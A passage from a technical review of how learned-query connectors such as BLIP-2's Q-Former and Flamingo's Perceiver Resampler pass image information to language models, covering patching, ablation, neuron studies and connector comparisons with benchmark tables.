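Removing any one of the three queries lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.86, a loss of 0.05 on the normalized scale. A researcher who removed the 32 queries one at a time would find no effect for 29 of them and a small effect for three, and might conclude that no query encodes color. However, restoring any one of the three in the blue-bus run recovers 70% of the effect, so each is nearly sufficient by itself even though none is necessary.

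Part of this asymmetry could come from the probability scale, since probabilities change little near their ceiling. Log-odds have no ceiling, but they still give 0.65 for restoring one query and 0.09 for removing one, so the conclusion stays the same.

The opposite pattern is also possible. If one query represents the first digit of a route number and another the second, restoring either one alone leaves the answer wrong, while removing either one makes a correct answer wrong. An experiment that only restored queries would miss both. Running each test on each query, plus the two unmixed sets, takes 66 runs of the language model per pair of images but only two runs of the resampler.

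Groups of queries are harder to cover than single queries because BLIP-2 has 496 pairs and about 4.3 billion possible groups, so a search has to be selective. One approach is to rank the queries by their effect when restored alone, remove them cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and compare the damage with the damage from removing random groups of the same size. This would also test whether queries with near-identical relevance maps substitute for each other.

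### What to put in a query's place

When there is no matched pair of images, as when testing whether query 7 matters for captions in general, researchers have to replace the query's output with something neutral. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists the usual options: a vector from another example, an average over many examples, a vector of zeros, and the vector that results from a noisy input.

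Setting a query's output to zero usually does more than remove its information about the image. Suppose one entry of query 7's output lies between 4 and 6 for every photograph, with an average of 5. The information is in the variation around 5, but setting the entry to 0 moves it five times as far from the average as any photograph does. The language model has never received such a vector, so accuracy could drop because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing. In BLIP-2, the linear layer after the Q-Former also turns a vector of zeros into its bias, so zeroing doesn't clear the position.

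Averaging query 7's output over many images removes most of what is specific to one image and keeps what the images share. This constant part may matter if the language model learned to rely on it during training. Each query needs its own average because the constant part may differ between positions. In InstructBLIP, the average should also come from runs with the same instruction, because the instruction affects the outputs.

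An average output can contain values that no photograph produces. For example, if an entry is +1 for half of all photographs and −1 for the other half, its average is 0. Using outputs from randomly chosen photographs avoids this problem, but it requires more runs and brings in content from those photographs, which may suggest a wrong answer.

Another option is to block attention to a query. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this method, called "attention knockout", which subtracts infinity from the chosen attention scores before they become weights. The blocked weights are then zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. The paper notes that a knockout measures how much the model's performance drops without a path, but not whether the model uses that path in normal operation. In a left-to-right language model, the position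 of learned query 8 can also read query 7, so blocking the text from query 7 leaves an indirect route open through query 8.

*The Narrow Gate* (2024) used knockouts to test image positions that receive strong attention from text. In Chameleon-7B, a model without a resampler, blocking attention from text to the end-of-image marker cut the VQAv2 score from 0.51 to 0.25 and the COCO captioning score from 0.48 to 0.04. Blocking the 32nd position, which also receives strong attention, left the scores at 0.51 and 0.49. A single position can therefore carry most of the image information a model uses, but attention alone doesn't identify that position.

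### Tracing the original BLIP

No published study appears to have swapped individual query outputs of a Q-Former or a Perceiver Resampler between images. Liao and colleagues removed groups of BLIP-2's queries but did not replace them. The other interventions act on different models or at different sites, usually inside the language model.

Palit and colleagues were among the first to apply patching to a vision-language model. They studied BLIP, BLIP-2's predecessor, which has no Q-Former or learned queries. Its question encoder attends to all 577 vectors from the image encoder, and a decoder generates the answer from the encoded question.

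For the corrupted run, they multiplied every image vector by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. They then restored one vector at a time, at one word and one layer of the question encoder or the decoder, and calculated the normalized effect. They used color questions from the COCO-QA dataset because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly. BLIP scored only 3% on counting questions, largely because it wrote digits where the dataset's answers are words.

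Restoring a vector in the question encoder had a substantial average effect over 200 questions only in the last of the encoder's 12 layers. In the decoder, the last three layers mattered most. Palit and colleagues suggest that vision and language may stay separate until the end, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that also contribute.

The architecture makes the second explanation likely. BLIP's question encoder attends to the image vectors in every layer. If an experiment restores the activation for the word "color" at layer 4, the next seven layers still attend to the corrupted image and can overwrite the restored activation. After a restoration at the last layer, no encoder layers remain to overwrite it. The late effects are therefore compatible with color information entering the question's representation much earlier.

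The study provides no direct evidence about queries, since BLIP has none and all the patched vectors belong to words. The noise also corrupts the whole image at once, so the study can't separate color from any other property. The average effect varied with the strength of the noise and was negative at a few settings, which is a good reason to compare two ordinary photographs instead of adding noise.

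### Edited photographs and attention heads in InstructBLIP

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) created pairs of original and edited photographs for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 in *V-SEAM*. They began with 12,647 yes-or-no questions from GQA about colors, materials, objects, actions and spatial relations. GPT-4o changed one element of each question, for instance "red" to "green". A segmentation model then found the relevant region of the photograph, and an image editor changed only that region. The researchers discarded about 10% of the edits after inspecting them.

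To check how much else had changed, they compared each original with its altered version using LLaVA's vision encoder. For the color questions, the average similarity was 0.92 after a local edit, 0.69 when an image generator redrew the whole picture, and 0.60 when they masked a region. With Gaussian noise, it ranged from 0.88 to 0.34, depending on the noise's strength.

The patching experiments kept only cases in which the model answered correctly for the original photograph and incorrectly for the edited one. This makes the effects easy to interpret, but it excludes every case in which the model failed to detect the edit, which is where the resampler might have lost the detail. The experiments can therefore trace how surviving information travels without measuring how much was lost.

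Wang and colleagues restored vectors from the original run at different layers of the language model. They conclude that both models process the visual input in roughly the first six layers, connect it with the text until about layer 15, and then rely mainly on the question's words. The paper's "query tokens" appear to be the words of the question, not the learned queries.

In InstructBLIP, these results describe when the language model reads the query outputs. Restoring all 32 positions before the first layer would fully recover the answer, for the same reason that a full swap does. The effect fades in later layers because by then the words have taken up information from the edited image. The paper doesn't restore the 32 positions one by one.

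The study's second experiment gives more evidence about what the queries contain. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head in the language model with the average of the other heads in its layer. They ranked the heads by how much each helped on questions the model got right and how much each hurt on questions it got wrong. The table gives InstructBLIP's accuracy in percent after changes to the top 10 heads of each kind. "Rescaled" means that the researchers amplified helpful heads by up to a factor of two and weakened harmful ones.

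| Change to the language model | Color | Material | Indoor objects | Actions | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.53 | 81.38 | 87.14 | 90.88 | 87.64 |
| 10 random heads removed | 77.53 | 81.15 | 87.14 | 91.86 | 86.51 |
| 10 helpful heads removed | 75.47 | 80.23 | 80.45 | 81.17 | 71.90 |
| 10 harmful heads removed | 80.47 | 85.08 | 92.78 | 95.19 | 95.59 |
| Rescaled | 81.27 | 86.84 | 92.83 | 96.03 | 96.77 |

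All the changes are in the language model, so the query outputs are identical in every row. Rescaling still cut the error rate on spatial relations from 12.4% to 3.2%. The questions have about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, so correcting a general preference for one of them would help only if the model had some evidence of the right answer. Unless the wording of the questions gives the answers away, most of these errors occurred because the language model failed to properly use information that was present in the 32 query outputs.

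The gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the heads using the same questions on which they measured accuracy. When they chose the heads using a random 10% of the data, accuracy on spatial relations rose only to 90.05%, but with 30% it reached 95.64%. On COCO-QA, which they did not use to choose the heads, InstructBLIP's accuracy rose from 65.54% to 68.49% on color and from 67.39% to 69.01% on location.

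InstructBLIP's 87.64% on spatial relations is also far above what the linear probes of Pantazopoulos and colleagues reached on VSR. However, the GQA questions are simpler, with common objects and relations such as "right of". Running the probes on the GQA questions would show how much of the gap comes from the questions.

The edited photographs would work well for the missing experiment, in which researchers would patch single queries. An edit to one region can change all 32 outputs because the queries exchange information in the Q-Former, and patching would show which changes affect the answer. As a control, researchers could swap outputs between photographs that differ in a detail irrelevant to the question.

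### Task vectors in Idefics2

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, patched Idefics2, which does have a Perceiver Resampler. They were studying how the model represents a task, such as naming a country's capital, so they patched a text position near the end of the prompt rather than the query outputs.

They first gave the model five text examples, such as "Greece" followed by "Athens". From a middle layer, they took the vector at the separator between the last question and its answer, which summarizes the task. They then inserted this "task vector" at the corresponding position of a new run that contained only an image, with no examples or instructions. The table shows the share of correct first tokens on test images for three of the six tasks, and the average over all six.

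| What Idefics2 received with the image | Capital of a country | Latin name of an animal | Color of a food | Six-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Five text examples in the prompt | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Five image examples in the prompt | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Task vector from five text examples | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would average 0.14. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model represents a task much the same way whether it learned the task from text or images.

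The results also bear on the resampler, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Idefics2's resampler receives no text, so its 64 query outputs for a given test image are the same in all four rows. With text examples in the prompt, the model named the right capital for 11% of the images. With patching, it did so for 61%, using the same query outputs. For most of the images, then, the outputs contained the country's identity, and the unpatched language model had not applied the task to it. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that the resampler lost this information.

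The task vector can't have supplied the answers, because it came from text about other countries. Vectors from Mistral, the text-only model that Idefics2 was built from, worked equally well, with an average of 0.52.

Recognizing a country or an animal requires only the gist of an image. Luo and colleagues also tried three narrower tasks based on VQAv2, using written descriptions of other images as text examples. Patching gave 0.93 for the type of food, 0.59 for what a man is holding and 0.56 for the color of a shirt. These scores suggest that some details of color and action reach the language model through the queries. But a few common colors probably account for many of the shirt answers, and the paper gives no score for always guessing the most common color. None of the paper's experiments examines the 64 outputs separately, so the color could be in one of them or in all.

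### Neurons inside and after the Q-Former

Several studies intervene on neurons, the individual units in a network's feed-forward layers. *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the resampler, because some of the neurons it switches off are inside InstructBLIP's Q-Former.

They recorded how often each neuron was active on images from five domains: everyday scenes, medicine, driving, documents and remote sensing. They then selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one or two domains. Switching off the selected neurons in the Q-Former changed accuracy as follows.

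| Neurons switched off | Everyday scenes | Medicine | Driving | Remote sensing | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 28.1 | 20.6 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| Domain-specific, in the Q-Former | 67.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 33.1 | 24.6 |

Accuracy went up in three domains and down slightly in two, although the intervention moved the vectors in the language model's last layer by between 3% and 15% of their length. Huo and colleagues infer that the models don't make full use of domain-specific information. But redundancy would produce the same results, since the remaining neurons might supply the information needed to answer. A neuron that responds to the look of an X-ray may also have little to do with answering a question about it.

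This experiment can't identify the role of a single query because all 32 queries share the Q-Former's neurons, so switching off a neuron affects every query. Switching off a neuron is less drastic than zeroing a query, however. These neurons are often inactive in ordinary use, so an activation of zero is a normal input to the rest of the network.

In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) studied neurons in the language models of InstructBLIP and LLaVA. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the amount it adds to the score of a given word, such as "church". The highest-scoring neurons were often interpretable. For example, one in InstructBLIP raised the scores of "Church", "churches" and the German "Kirche".

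In one test, they shuffled the image vectors, which in InstructBLIP are the 32 query outputs, before passing them to the language model. Many of the top neurons for a given noun stayed the same. This suggests that the language model recognizes what a query output contains even when it arrives at an unfamiliar position. But the comparison covers only nouns that appeared in the captions both before and after shuffling, so it leaves out any object the model stopped mentioning. It remains unclear how much shuffling harms the answers.

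Pan and colleagues also edited the output weights of selected neurons. After one edit, InstructBLIP described a photograph of a white cat sleeping in a tree as "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". The edit changed only the language model and left the query outputs as they were, so a wrong caption can be a poor guide to what the queries contain.

The connector may nonetheless influence where the language model processes an image. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, asked InstructBLIP for the same facts about an entity with and without a picture. The two conditions' sets of 1,000 highest-scoring neurons had an overlap of 0.022. These neurons were in earlier layers with a picture than with text alone. In LLaVA and Qwen-VL, they were mostly in deep layers in both conditions.

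Fu and colleagues suggest that the connector and the point where the model combines image and text could explain this difference. But Qwen-VL also uses learned queries, so their presence alone can't be the reason. The three models were also trained differently, so a fair test would attach different connectors to the same language model.

### Many readings of the same latents

Flamingo calls for a different patching procedure, because each of its gated cross-attention layers reads the query outputs, or latents, again. If $h_t$ is the vector at text position $t$ and $Z$ the set of latents, the attention part of layer $\ell$ computes

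$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \tanh(\alpha_\ell)\, r_\ell(h_t, Z),$$

where $r_\ell$ is the layer's reading of the latents and $\alpha_\ell$ its trained gate.

Replacing latent 7 in $Z$ changes what every gated cross-attention layer reads. Like patching a query output in BLIP-2, this tests the latent's overall contribution to the answer. Replacing $Z$ at layer $\ell$ alone tests how much the answer depends on that layer's access to the image. If all 12 gated layers of the largest model read the color of a bus, restoring the correct latents at one layer leaves the other 11 reading the wrong color. The effect could be close to zero even though the latents encode the color and the model uses it.

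Copying the finished reading $r_\ell$ from the red-bus run is a different intervention, because the reading depends on the text vector $h_t$ as well as on $Z$. By layer $\ell$, the text vector in that run already contains information about the red bus from earlier layers, so a large effect could come partly from those layers. Changing $Z$ while keeping the text vector from the blue-bus run avoids this.

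Swapping one latent can change both its key, which determines how much attention it receives, and its value, which is the content it contributes. Because the attention weights sum to one, a new key also changes the weights on the other 63 latents. Replacing the value while holding the attention weights fixed would isolate the effect of the content.

A zeroed latent still receives attention. Its key is zero, so its attention score is zero, but softmax exponentiates the score, and the exponential of zero is one. Its value is also zero, so it adds nothing to the layer's output but leaves less attention for the other latents, which weakens that output. Blocking attention to the latent removes it completely.

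The trained gates give a rough idea of which layers matter. Alayrac and colleagues tracked them in the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo and found that their absolute values rose quickly from zero in all layers and tended to be larger in later ones. They conclude that every layer seems to use the visual information. But a layer's contribution also depends on the size and direction of $r_\ell$, so a large gate value doesn't prove that the layer affects the answer. Patching the layers one at a time would measure that effect.

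When a Flamingo prompt contains several images, the text attends only to the most recent one. The latents of an earlier example image can therefore influence the final answer only through the text that follows that image, so patching them tests how the model learns from the example, not how it processes the image being asked about.

Published interventions on models of this type act on the language model's attention heads. *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (2025) imitates the effect of prompt examples by adding trained vectors to the heads of Idefics2 and Idefics-9b, the latter of which uses cross-attention. These vectors steer a model toward a task, but the method doesn't compare the latents of different images.

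*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) used patching on OpenFlamingo-4B, an open reproduction of Flamingo with cross-attention before every second block. Each consistent prompt contained four example images with the same relation, such as "above", and then a new image in which the model had to name the object above a given one. In the corrupted prompts, the examples showed four different relations. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time, at the last text position, with its average from consistent prompts. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. The sum of the top 10 heads' average outputs formed a "function vector" for the relation.

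The clean and corrupted prompts differ in the relation their examples illustrate, so the heads found this way respond to the task more than to the content of the final image. They provide evidence about how the language model represents "above", but not about which latents represent the objects' positions.

The accuracy figures don't help with that question either. On images with objects that had not appeared in training, OpenFlamingo scored 9.4% with four examples, 11% with the function vector and 13.6% after the researchers trained the vector further. Each image contains five objects besides the one in the question, so naming one of those five at random would score 20%. Qwen3-VL, which doesn't use a Perceiver Resampler, reached 72.2% with its trained vector. Fu and colleagues show that function vectors improve both models, but OpenFlamingo's scores are too low to establish that it used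 the objects' locations. Its latents may lack those locations, or its language model may be unable to use them. Swapping latents between two images with the same objects in different places could help distinguish these explanations, if researchers first found questions that OpenFlamingo answers reliably.

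## What changes when the resampler is removed, resized or retrained

Probing and patching mostly study a model as it was trained. In training experiments, researchers remove the resampler, give it more queries or replace it with another connector, then train again and compare the results. If a model learns to read small print only when the resampler is removed, the resampler is a likely cause of the earlier failure.

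A worse result can have two sources, however. Let $L^*_A$ be the lowest loss that a model with connector $A$ could reach under ideal training, and $g_A$ the extra loss that the actual training run leaves. The measured difference between connectors $A$ and $B$ is then

$$(L^*_A + g_A) - (L^*_B + g_B) = (L^*_A - L^*_B) + (g_A - g_B).$$

The first difference on the right reflects what each connector can pass on for the language model to use, and the second reflects how hard each connector is to train. An experiment measures only the sum of the two differences, much as a reconstruction loss combines the resampler's error with the decoder's.

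### A Flamingo model that failed to memorize its documents

Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe a removal experiment in an appendix to *NVLM*, their report on NVIDIA's family of vision-language models of the same name. They took a pretrained Flamingo model built on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model and fine-tuned it on 30,000 samples to transcribe text from documents. They wanted to see whether it could overfit, meaning drive the loss on its own training data to zero. With the Perceiver Resampler in place, the loss was still around 0.4 after many passes through the data. When they removed the resampler and trained only the cross-attention layers, the loss had reached 0 by the same training step.

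If the loss is the usual average per token in natural logarithms, 0.4 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 67%, which is poor for text it had been trained on repeatedly.

The model can memorize a document without reading it if the image vectors identify which of the 30,000 samples is on the page and the trained layers store the matching text. Fifteen yes-or-no values are enough to tell 30,000 samples apart, and the resampler's output has room for far more, so lack of space can't explain the plateau. The resampler might still have produced nearly the same output for every page of print, since training on web images and captions does little to train it to distinguish them. Fine-tuning could correct that if the resampler's weights were trainable, but the appendix doesn't specify whether they were.

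In Flamingo's standard design, the gated cross-attention layers, like the resampler, ignore the order of the vectors they read, so removing the resampler doesn't restore any order. With or without it, the model can locate a piece of text only from the content of the vectors. Dai and colleagues therefore can't be literally right about this design when they suggest that attention to the latents may "shuffle the spatial information among the image patches", making it hard for the later cross-attention layers to disentangle.

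A looser version of the idea is more plausible. Without the resampler, a text token predicting the word "invoice" can attend to the few patches that show that word. With the resampler, it can attend only to outputs that may each blend several parts of the page. Blending makes the page's text harder to read out, even if the outputs still contain all of it.

Slow optimization would produce much the same result. The error signal has to pass through the resampler's layers, which had already been trained to summarize images for another purpose. Comparing the two versions at the same step doesn't show where the slower one would have ended up. But the version without the resampler was also at a disadvantage, because its cross-attention layers had presumably learned to use resampler outputs and now received patch features. It still reached zero, so the difference in difficulty must be large.

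Removing the resampler changed the number of vectors, the mixing of their content and the depth of the network at once. A resampler with one query per patch would keep the mixing and the depth without reducing the number of vectors. Results on new documents would also help, since a training loss of 0 doesn't show that the model without the resampler had learned to read.

### Flamingo's own comparison of connectors

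The resampler outperformed two alternatives in DeepMind's original tests. Alayrac and colleagues replaced it in the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo with either a plain transformer or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple feed-forward network, keeping the total number of parameters the same. They trained each version on a shorter schedule than the final models and gave it four examples per task. Of the five benchmarks, COCO and VATEX test captioning, and the other three test question answering. VATEX and MSVDQA use videos. The overall score is the average of the five results after dividing each by the best published result on that benchmark.

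| Connector | COCO | VATEX | OKVQA | VQAv2 | MSVDQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiver Resampler | 86.5 | 53.4 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 70.7 |
| Transformer | 83.2 | 48.3 | 41.7 | 55.6 | 31.5 | 66.7 |
| MLP | 78.6 | 44.7 | 42.2 | 54.7 | 35.2 | 66.6 |

The resampler's lead comes almost entirely from captions and video. On questions about photographs, the three connectors score within about a point of one another. None of the five benchmarks focuses on reading documents, so the table doesn't contradict the NVLM experiment. A module could summarize scenes well and still make printed text hard to read.

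The training problem also applies when the resampler performs best. The transformer and the MLP may have passed on just as much information, but in a form that the gated layers were slower to learn from, so both would score lower after a short training schedule.

### Adding queries

If the number of query outputs limits how much detail gets through, adding queries should help. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To Preserve or To Compress* with several types of connector. They used the LLaVA-1.5 training recipe for every connector, with about 1.23 million samples and LLaMA 2 as the language model. The table shows results on four benchmarks at a resolution of 336 pixels, where the encoder produces 576 patch features.

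| Connector | Vectors | TextVQA | VQAv2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | 64 | 45.3 | 67.5 | 53.8 | 81.0 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 53.3 | 76.1 |
| Average pooling | 64 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 59.2 | 84.0 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 53.9 | 76.4 | 60.1 | 85.0 |
| Two-layer MLP | 576 | 56.4 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 85.6 |

Pooling improved on all four benchmarks when its output grew from 64 to 144 vectors. The Q-Former gained 1.5 points on TextVQA but did worse on the other three, though not always by much. At 224 pixels, the larger Q-Former's CIDEr score for describing marked objects in RefCOCOg fell from 32.2 to 13.4.

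A larger study, *LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. It compared a resampler with a connector that concatenates the features of neighboring patches and passes them through an MLP. Both versions used the same vision encoder (SigLIP 2), language model (Qwen3) and training data, and both cut large images into slices before encoding them. The researchers reduced the number of vectors either 16-fold or 4-fold. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

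| Training samples | Resampler, 16-fold | Resampler, 4-fold | Merging, 16-fold | Merging, 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 67.5 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| 8 million | 69.4 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| 16 million | 72.1 | Not reported | 72.5 | Not reported |

With 4-fold compression, the language model receives four times as many vectors as with 16-fold compression. That raised the merging connector's average by 2.4 and 2.7 points. The resampler's average fell by 0.2 points with 4 million samples and by 2.8 with 8 million. The drop was especially large on OCRBench, a test of reading text. With 8 million samples, the resampler scored 78.3 with the smaller set of outputs and 68.7 with the larger one, while merging rose from 79.1 to 83.6. (These figures come from the paper's detailed results. A summary table in its main text gives averages between 1.5 and 2 points lower, with the same pattern.)

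The larger resampler's lower score must come from training, or from the language model's difficulty with a longer input, because the larger resampler can pass on at least as much information as the smaller one. With four times as many queries, it could use four copies of each original query and return the same outputs four times over. Fang and colleagues also conclude that capacity isn't the decisive factor. Doubling the data from 4 to 8 million samples lowered the larger resampler's OCRBench score from 73.9 to 68.7, which is another sign of trouble in training.

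Other experiments found small gains from more queries. *Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a resampler's average score on spatial tasks rose from 43.9 with 144 queries to 45.6 with 256. Hu and colleagues' Matryoshka model gained about a point when it used 256 queries instead of 64. According to Fang and colleagues, *MM1*, a 2024 study of how to build vision-language models, found that the type of connector hardly matters compared with image resolution and the number of visual tokens.

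The results of Lin and colleagues conflict directly with those of *MM1*, and the amount of training may be part of the reason. With 16-fold compression, the resampler in *LLaVA-UHD v4* trailed merging by 0.7 points at 4 million samples, 1.2 at 8 million and 0.4 at 16 million. The gap did not shrink steadily, but the last one is small enough to fit *MM1*'s conclusion. The Q-Former that Lin and colleagues trained on 1.23 million samples trailed pooling by 9.2 points on VQAv2 with the same number of vectors, and its training loss fell more slowly than that of any other connector. They warn that their findings may not hold with far more data, and by their count InstructBLIP had 130.2 million training samples.

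### Giving each output a place in the image

Pooling and merging also differ from a resampler in that each of their outputs summarizes a fixed region. Cha and colleagues argue that this is the important difference. In their example of a resampler's attention map, the queries attend mostly to a man and little to the meals, the cups and the people in the background. Their resampler also did worse than a linear connector on six spatial tasks, but the linear connector keeps every patch, so preserving location is not the only difference between the two.

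One of *Honeybee*'s two replacements, the D-Abstractor, still uses learned queries. Each query has a reference point and gathers features from locations near it. The points are initially spread evenly over the image, so the queries don't have to learn to cover it from scratch, though they can shift where they sample. *Honeybee* reports a better balance between accuracy and speed for connectors with this kind of local bias.

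If the missing grid were the Q-Former's main problem, the Q-Former should do worst on questions about local detail. Lin and colleagues sorted tasks from three benchmarks into coarse perception, such as identifying the style or setting of an image, and fine perception, such as reading text or locating an object. The table shows how many points the Q-Former trailed average pooling by when both used 144 vectors.

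| Image resolution | Gap in coarse perception | Gap in fine perception |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 336 pixels | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 448 pixels | 4.7 | 12.0 |

Only the highest resolution shows the expected pattern. At 224 and 336 pixels, the Q-Former was about as far behind on the general character of an image as on its details. Lin and colleagues suggest that attention disrupts positional information, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain the coarse results and propose slow training as a further explanation. A Q-Former that hadn't finished learning would do worse on everything, which is closer to what the first two rows show. Yao and colleagues' comparison with pooling also used a short training run, so its results are ambiguous in the same way.

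A side experiment in *LLaVA-UHD v4* isolates the role of place more cleanly. Fang and colleagues compressed the image inside the vision encoder, after its sixth layer, by turning each 2 × 2 block of patches into one vector. A second step after the encoder brought the total reduction to 16-fold. They tried several ways of combining the four patches, all with 8 million training samples:

| How the four patches become one | Average score |
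|---|---|
| Plain average | 69.6 |
| Joined end to end, then an MLP | 69.8 |
| Cross-attention, with the average of the block as the query | 69.9 |
| Cross-attention, with the top-left patch as the query | 70.5 |
| Self-attention within the block, then an MLP that reuses the encoder's weights | 70.7 |

Compressing only after the encoder scored 70.6. Cross-attention reduces each block to weighted averages, as a resampler does with the whole image, yet it did at least as well as joining the four patches in full. Averaging by attention seems to do little harm when it covers four neighboring patches. This may not hold for a resampler, because these queries come from the image instead of being learned, and the encoder's remaining layers can adapt to the compressed input. Still, the result makes it more likely that a resampler's difficulties come from its queries attending to the whole image than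 from the averaging itself.

Learned queries can acquire spatial information without a built-in grid. When Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained the Q-Former jointly with a probe, accuracy at locating objects more than doubled. A resampler has to learn the spatial information that a grid provides by design, and caption training may not teach it.

### Comparing models with and without a Q-Former on synthetic images

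*AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) appears to show that switching off a Q-Former makes a model more reliable. The study found that vision-language models generally hallucinate more about AI-generated images than about photographs of the same things, a difference it calls "hallucination bias". To make each pair, the researchers had GPT-4V describe a photograph, used GPT-3.5 to correct and shorten the description, and gave the result to the image generator Stable Diffusion. They kept the generated image that best matched the photograph.

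They report that this bias shrank when they turned off the Q-Former, and that the vectors for a photograph and its synthetic counterpart moved closer together. However, they tested this by comparing two versions of MiniGPT-4, an open model built on BLIP-2's components, rather than by bypassing the module within a single model. The version with a Q-Former uses the language model Vicuna, while the version without one uses LLaMA-2-Chat. The difference in results could therefore have come from the connector, the language model, or anything else that differed in how the two versions were trained.

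The results for other models show no consistent link between the type of connector and the drop in score on synthetic images. On AMBER, a hallucination benchmark with about 1,000 images, the overall score was 6.57 points lower for synthetic images in the first LLaVA and 4.27 points lower in LLaVA-1.5, neither of which has learned queries. The gap was smaller in two models that do have them, 3.79 points in Qwen-VL and 1.01 in mPLUG-Owl. But on randomly chosen questions from POPE, Qwen-VL had the largest gap, 7.70 points, and mPLUG-Owl the smallest, 1.30.

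The distances between vectors are also hard to interpret as a loss of information. A connector that returned the same output for every image would give a distance of zero between each photograph and its synthetic counterpart, despite discarding all information about the images. Generated images always differ somewhat from the originals, so a larger distance after the Q-Former could mean that its queries preserve or amplify those differences. The Q-Former may treat synthetic images as unusual, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but that is a different problem from dropping detail.

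Bypassing the resampler or Q-Former would require retraining, because a language model that has only received query outputs has never learned to use patch features. Researchers could train two copies of one language model on the same data, one with a Q-Former and one without, then give both the same pairs of images.

### Where fine-tuning adds capacity

Retraining can also target the parts of a Q-Former separately. In *Towards Efficient Visual-Language Alignment of the Q-Former for Visual Reasoning Tasks*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned InstructBLIP with LoRA, which keeps a trained weight matrix fixed and learns a small correction to add to it. They matched full fine-tuning of the Q-Former while training less than 2% as many parameters.

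To compare the Q-Former's layers, they used AdaLoRA, a variant that decides during training how large each correction may be. It writes the new matrix as

$$W' = W + BEA ,$$

where $E$ is a diagonal matrix. Each nonzero entry of $E$ gives the correction one more independent direction, and the number of such directions is its rank. Every matrix started with a rank of 12. AdaLoRA then removed the entries to which the training loss was least sensitive, until the average rank was 8. Matrices whose corrections mattered more kept a higher rank.

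On IconQA, a set of questions about abstract diagrams, the self-attention layers kept the most rank, followed by the cross-attention and then the feed-forward layers. On ScienceQA, whose questions involve longer texts, rank was spread more evenly and self-attention kept noticeably less. The distribution for image captioning on Flickr30k resembled that for IconQA, while the one for VizWiz was closer to that for ScienceQA. Kim and colleagues conclude that self-attention is more important for perceptual tasks. They point out that InstructBLIP's queries receive the text of the question in the self-attention layers and can learn there which visual features to extract.

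But the rank AdaLoRA gives a layer reflects how much the layer needs to change, not how much the model depends on it. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 5, and the new task requires the same factor. Its correction is zero, so AdaLoRA would give it no rank, although removing the layer would ruin the model. Another layer might multiply by 0.1 and need to multiply by 0.3. That layer would keep some rank even if the model could nearly do without it. Cross-attention is the clearest real case, because the queries can access the image only through it. If it already extracts what IconQA requires, it needs little correction, but without it the model would get no information from the diagram.

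The way Kim and colleagues averaged the ranks may also favor self-attention. They adapted only the query and value matrices in self-attention, but all four matrices in cross-attention. If key and output matrices generally need smaller corrections, including them would lower the average for cross-attention.

The other experiments tuned one type of layer at a time, using ordinary LoRA. The table shows the best accuracy across four ranks. The language model stayed frozen except in the last row.

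| What LoRA adapted | IconQA, FlanT5 | IconQA, Vicuna | ScienceQA, FlanT5 | ScienceQA, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 72.55 | 71.74 | 86.02 | 83.19 |
| Cross-attention | 73.92 | 73.39 | 86.32 | 83.29 |
| Feed-forward layers | 72.40 | 72.50 | 85.87 | 83.74 |
| All three | 73.31 | 73.92 | 86.61 | 85.18 |
| All three and the language model | 73.34 | 73.05 | 88.35 | 87.11 |

On IconQA, where AdaLoRA gave self-attention the most capacity, tuning cross-attention alone worked better than tuning self-attention alone with both language models. The comparison is fairly even, since each version adapted 24 matrices (two in each of 12 self-attention layers, or four in each of six cross-attention layers). However, all the results come from single runs, and tuning self-attention with FlanT5 on ScienceQA gave scores from 79.57% to 86.02% depending on the rank, so a lead of one or two points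 could easily be chance.

The last row is more relevant to lost detail. Adapting the language model as well raised accuracy on ScienceQA by almost two points but brought no clear gain on IconQA. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the larger role of language in ScienceQA. One would also expect this result if the remaining errors on IconQA arose before the language model, in either the queries or the patch features. To test that, researchers would have to freeze the Q-Former, train only the language model, and measure its accuracy with the original query outputs.

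### Which models still use learned queries

Several model families have moved away from resamplers. Qwen-VL used 256 learned queries, but Fang and colleagues list its successor, Qwen2-VL, among models that merge neighboring patches with an MLP. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3.5 do the same. Llama 3-V and the cross-attention version of NVLM keep Flamingo's gated layers but leave out the Perceiver Resampler. The NVLM appendix cites poor text recognition as the resampler's drawback.

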